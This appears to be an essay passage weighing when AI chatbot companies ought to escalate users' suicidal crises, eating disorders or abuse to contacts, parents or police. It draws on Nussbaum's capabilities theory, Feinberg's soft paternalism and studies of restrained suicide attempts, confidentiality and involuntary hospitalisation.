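A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason not to impose its own idea of a good life on them. Keeping people alive looks like a safer aim, because people can support it for many different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) similarly presents her list of capabilities as a "module" that people can connect to their own religious or secular beliefs.

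However, her module contains all ten capabilities, including play and affiliation, and she accepts only temporary priorities among them. Her view allows a chatbot to set aside a user's exam worries during a suicidal crisis, but doesn't support a permanent policy of taking only threats to survival seriously.

People can agree on Nussbaum's list partly because it asks them to support opportunities rather than functionings. She notes that the American Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. They would object to compulsory voting. Similarly, people who agree that everyone should have the chance to live may disagree about forcing help on an adult who refuses it, especially one who is already dying. Even Nussbaum's entry for life makes an exception for a life "so reduced as to be not worth living".

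### Crises that pass

Stopping a suicidal person may respect what she wants in the longer run. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended what he called soft paternalism. On this view, others may interfere with a dangerous choice if it isn't substantially voluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Acute distress or psychosis can make a choice much less voluntary. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, would override even a calm, informed choice for the person's own good.

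Whether such crises usually pass is partly a factual question. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. He found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, whereas opponents of a safety barrier had argued that people stopped there would "just go someplace else".

This is good evidence that most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide. But the other 6% is about 31 deaths. At a typical American suicide rate of about 12 per 100,000 a year, we would expect about one suicide among 515 people over 20 years. Even if only half of the 31 deaths were suicides, the group's risk was more than ten times the usual level. A single alert may help someone survive a crisis, but she may still need help for years.

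Restraint was not assigned at random, and people who hesitated may have been both easier to stop and less determined to die. Seiden compared the restrained group with 184 people whom an emergency room had treated after other suicide attempts in 1956 and 1957. Because they had also survived, the comparison can't show how much difference the restraint made. He also counted deaths and did not ask people whether they were glad someone had intervened. Physically holding someone back is also far more certain to work than texting her mother.

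Soft paternalism therefore supports a quick human review and brief contact to find out how someone is, but not indefinite monitoring. It is barely relevant to Trusted Contact, because the user has authorised the message in advance.

### Eating disorders and abuse

The table applies the four arguments to three threats.

| Reason for priority | Suicidal crisis | Eating disorder | Abuse by someone else |
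|---|---|---|---|
| Other functionings depend on what is under threat | Yes | Yes: adequate food | Yes: freedom from assault |
| The loss may be permanent | Yes | Yes, though usually slower | Yes, if injuries are severe or fatal |
| People with different values agree that it is bad | Mostly | Mostly | Almost all |
| The crisis may pass, and judgement may be impaired | Often | Judgement may be impaired for years | No general reason to doubt the victim's judgement |

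Only the last row clearly sets suicide apart. It gives a company a reason to briefly override a suicidal adult's refusal, but no similar reason to override a woman who doesn't want the police to know about her husband. With a child, however, adults can step in without first showing that the child's judgement is impaired.

It is sensible for reviewers to begin with the user who may die tonight, and defenders of the present rules could reply that priority is only about this timing. But that doesn't justify leaving a child's account of abuse unanswered the next morning.

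### Losses without a crisis

Wolff and de-Shalit begin their book with a 25-year-old woman from a small town in southern Israel. Her family pressed her to marry at 18, and she never finished high school. By 21 she had divorced twice and had a baby. Her father then insisted on a third marriage, to a man 30 years older who turned out to have no job or savings. She is poor and depressed, and she doubts she will ever fulfil her potential. If she had told a chatbot about each of these events as it happened, she might have gone seven years without sending a message that suggested a threat to her life.

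Her case counts strongly against attending only to survival, but it only weakly supports alerts, because the obvious person to alert would have been her father, who was part of the problem. She might have gained more from early, repeated and practical help, such as ways to finish school, sources of income and independent advice before she married again.

A broader functioning can therefore matter a lot and still call for a lower level of response. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's decision not to alert parents about a teenager who has lost her friends, provided ChatGPT offers her something more useful than a break reminder.

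### Fear of disclosure and harm from police visits

People tell a listener less when they expect him to tell others. In an experiment published in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a fictional doctor's visit. The share of students willing to disclose sensitive matters, including mental health, was 39% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality and 46.5% when he promised it. The promise also raised the share willing to return from 53% to 67%.

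Of the students promised unconditional confidentiality, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those promised confidentiality with exceptions. Even the promise with exceptions did better than saying nothing about confidentiality. A chatbot that explained in advance when it might alert someone could therefore lose less trust than one that left users to guess, although these students were imagining a visit to a doctor, not a crisis.

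Fear of the consequences also affects people already in therapy. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% gave fear of practical consequences as a reason, above all being sent to hospital against their will. The study included only clients who had hidden such thoughts, so it doesn't show how common concealment is.

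Police visits carry a more direct risk, because an armed response to someone in distress can kill the person it was meant to protect. About one in five people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024 had shown signs of mental illness. Most of these shootings did not follow a welfare check, and the database doesn't count visits that ended safely, so it can't be used to calculate the risk per visit.

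A police visit may also end in involuntary hospitalisation, which Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there committed patients much more readily than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have committed and others would not, hospitalisation roughly doubled the chance of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding doesn't apply to clear emergencies, where doctors would have agreed. But a looser rule for contacting the police would mainly add borderline cases, where doctors might disagree.

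The harms of escalation are a reason to warn users, to prefer contacting a friend or a mental health team over the police, and to keep emergency calls for clear and immediate danger. They don't justify ruling out escalation, because a user may have told nobody but the chatbot.

### Adults and teenagers

Altman puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom only for teenagers. Nussbaum's theory supports a division similar to OpenAI's, but not quite the same.

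Nussbaum rejects the philosopher Richard Arneson's view that governments should push adults into healthy lives. She is less definite about choices that destroy a person's capabilities, such as taking hard drugs, and leaves many of them to the political process. Suicide is the extreme case because it removes every later choice. Someone who values an adult's freedom therefore has a reason to prevent her suicide that doesn't apply to interfering with her diet or choice of friends, though that reason doesn't settle how much force others may use.

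Nussbaum also insists that governments must never humiliate people, even with their consent. If companies accepted a similar duty, it would affect how they intervene as well as when. A discreet message to a user's sister may do as much good as sending police to the house, and it is much less humiliating.

Nussbaum thinks the destruction of children's capabilities should be off-limits, and she would let a state require them to go to school, which goes beyond protecting their survival. If a fourteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has stopped going to school, Nussbaum's reasoning gives adults a strong claim to know. OpenAI's best reason for not telling them is that her school has probably noticed already, whereas if she were suicidal, nobody else might know.

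Her reasoning also depends on a child's development, which doesn't finish at 18. A company needs an age limit, but it could make the change less abrupt. Before parental alerts stop, ChatGPT could invite the teenager to name a Trusted Contact, who might be the same parent.

### One user, three policies

Suppose a 27-year-old woman tells ChatGPT over two months that she is hardly eating and often feels faint. She lives alone, has lost touch with her friends and has no Trusted Contact. She says she doesn't want to die, and she rejects every suggestion to see a doctor. Her refusal wouldn't be unusual, since Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

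| Policy | What it would gain | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate only when death is imminent | She keeps her privacy and can go on talking freely. Few people receive a mistaken visit | Nobody outside the chat learns of her illness for months, and the final danger may come without a message |
| Escalate on any survival-level threat | Someone may reach her while treatment could still prevent lasting damage | With no friend to alert, the company may have to send strangers. She may stop confiding in it, and many others would receive unwanted visits |
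| Offer graded help without escalation | She keeps control and may accept a small step. The chatbot can also address her isolation | If she keeps refusing or suddenly gets worse, nobody comes |

Escalating only when death is imminent works better for suicidal crises than for anorexia. A suicidal user may tell the chatbot about a plan, but heart conditions cause many deaths from anorexia, and a user with the illness may have no warning to report.

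Escalating every threat to survival would find her early, but it would also frighten many women who were in no immediate danger. Anorexia kills roughly five in every 1,000 patients a year, so if 1,000 women wrote messages like hers and had nobody to alert, the company might send 1,000 visits to prevent at most about five deaths in the first year. Her fainting may put her at higher risk than the average patient, though, and some of the visits might shorten an illness that would not have been fatal.

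With graded help, ChatGPT would first ask why she doesn't want to see a doctor. If she is afraid of a lecture about her weight, it could help her write down what she wants to say. If the cost worries her, it could look for a free clinic. It could explain which symptoms need urgent care, suggest that she write to one old friend, and later ask whether that friend might become her Trusted Contact. The main risk is that she comes to rely on ChatGPT for company and never takes any of these steps. Graded help also depends on good replies over a long conversation, where chatbots have been least reliable.

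For an adult like her, it is best to start with graded help, escalating only if death is imminent. A company should escalate much earlier for a fifteen-year-old in the same condition, provided it can find a safe adult to tell.

The reserve should also cover physical emergencies. Meta's planned system for contacting emergency services covers only the risk of suicide. If this woman wrote that she had collapsed and couldn't get up, a company willing to call an ambulance for a suicidal user would have no good reason to give her only a phone number.
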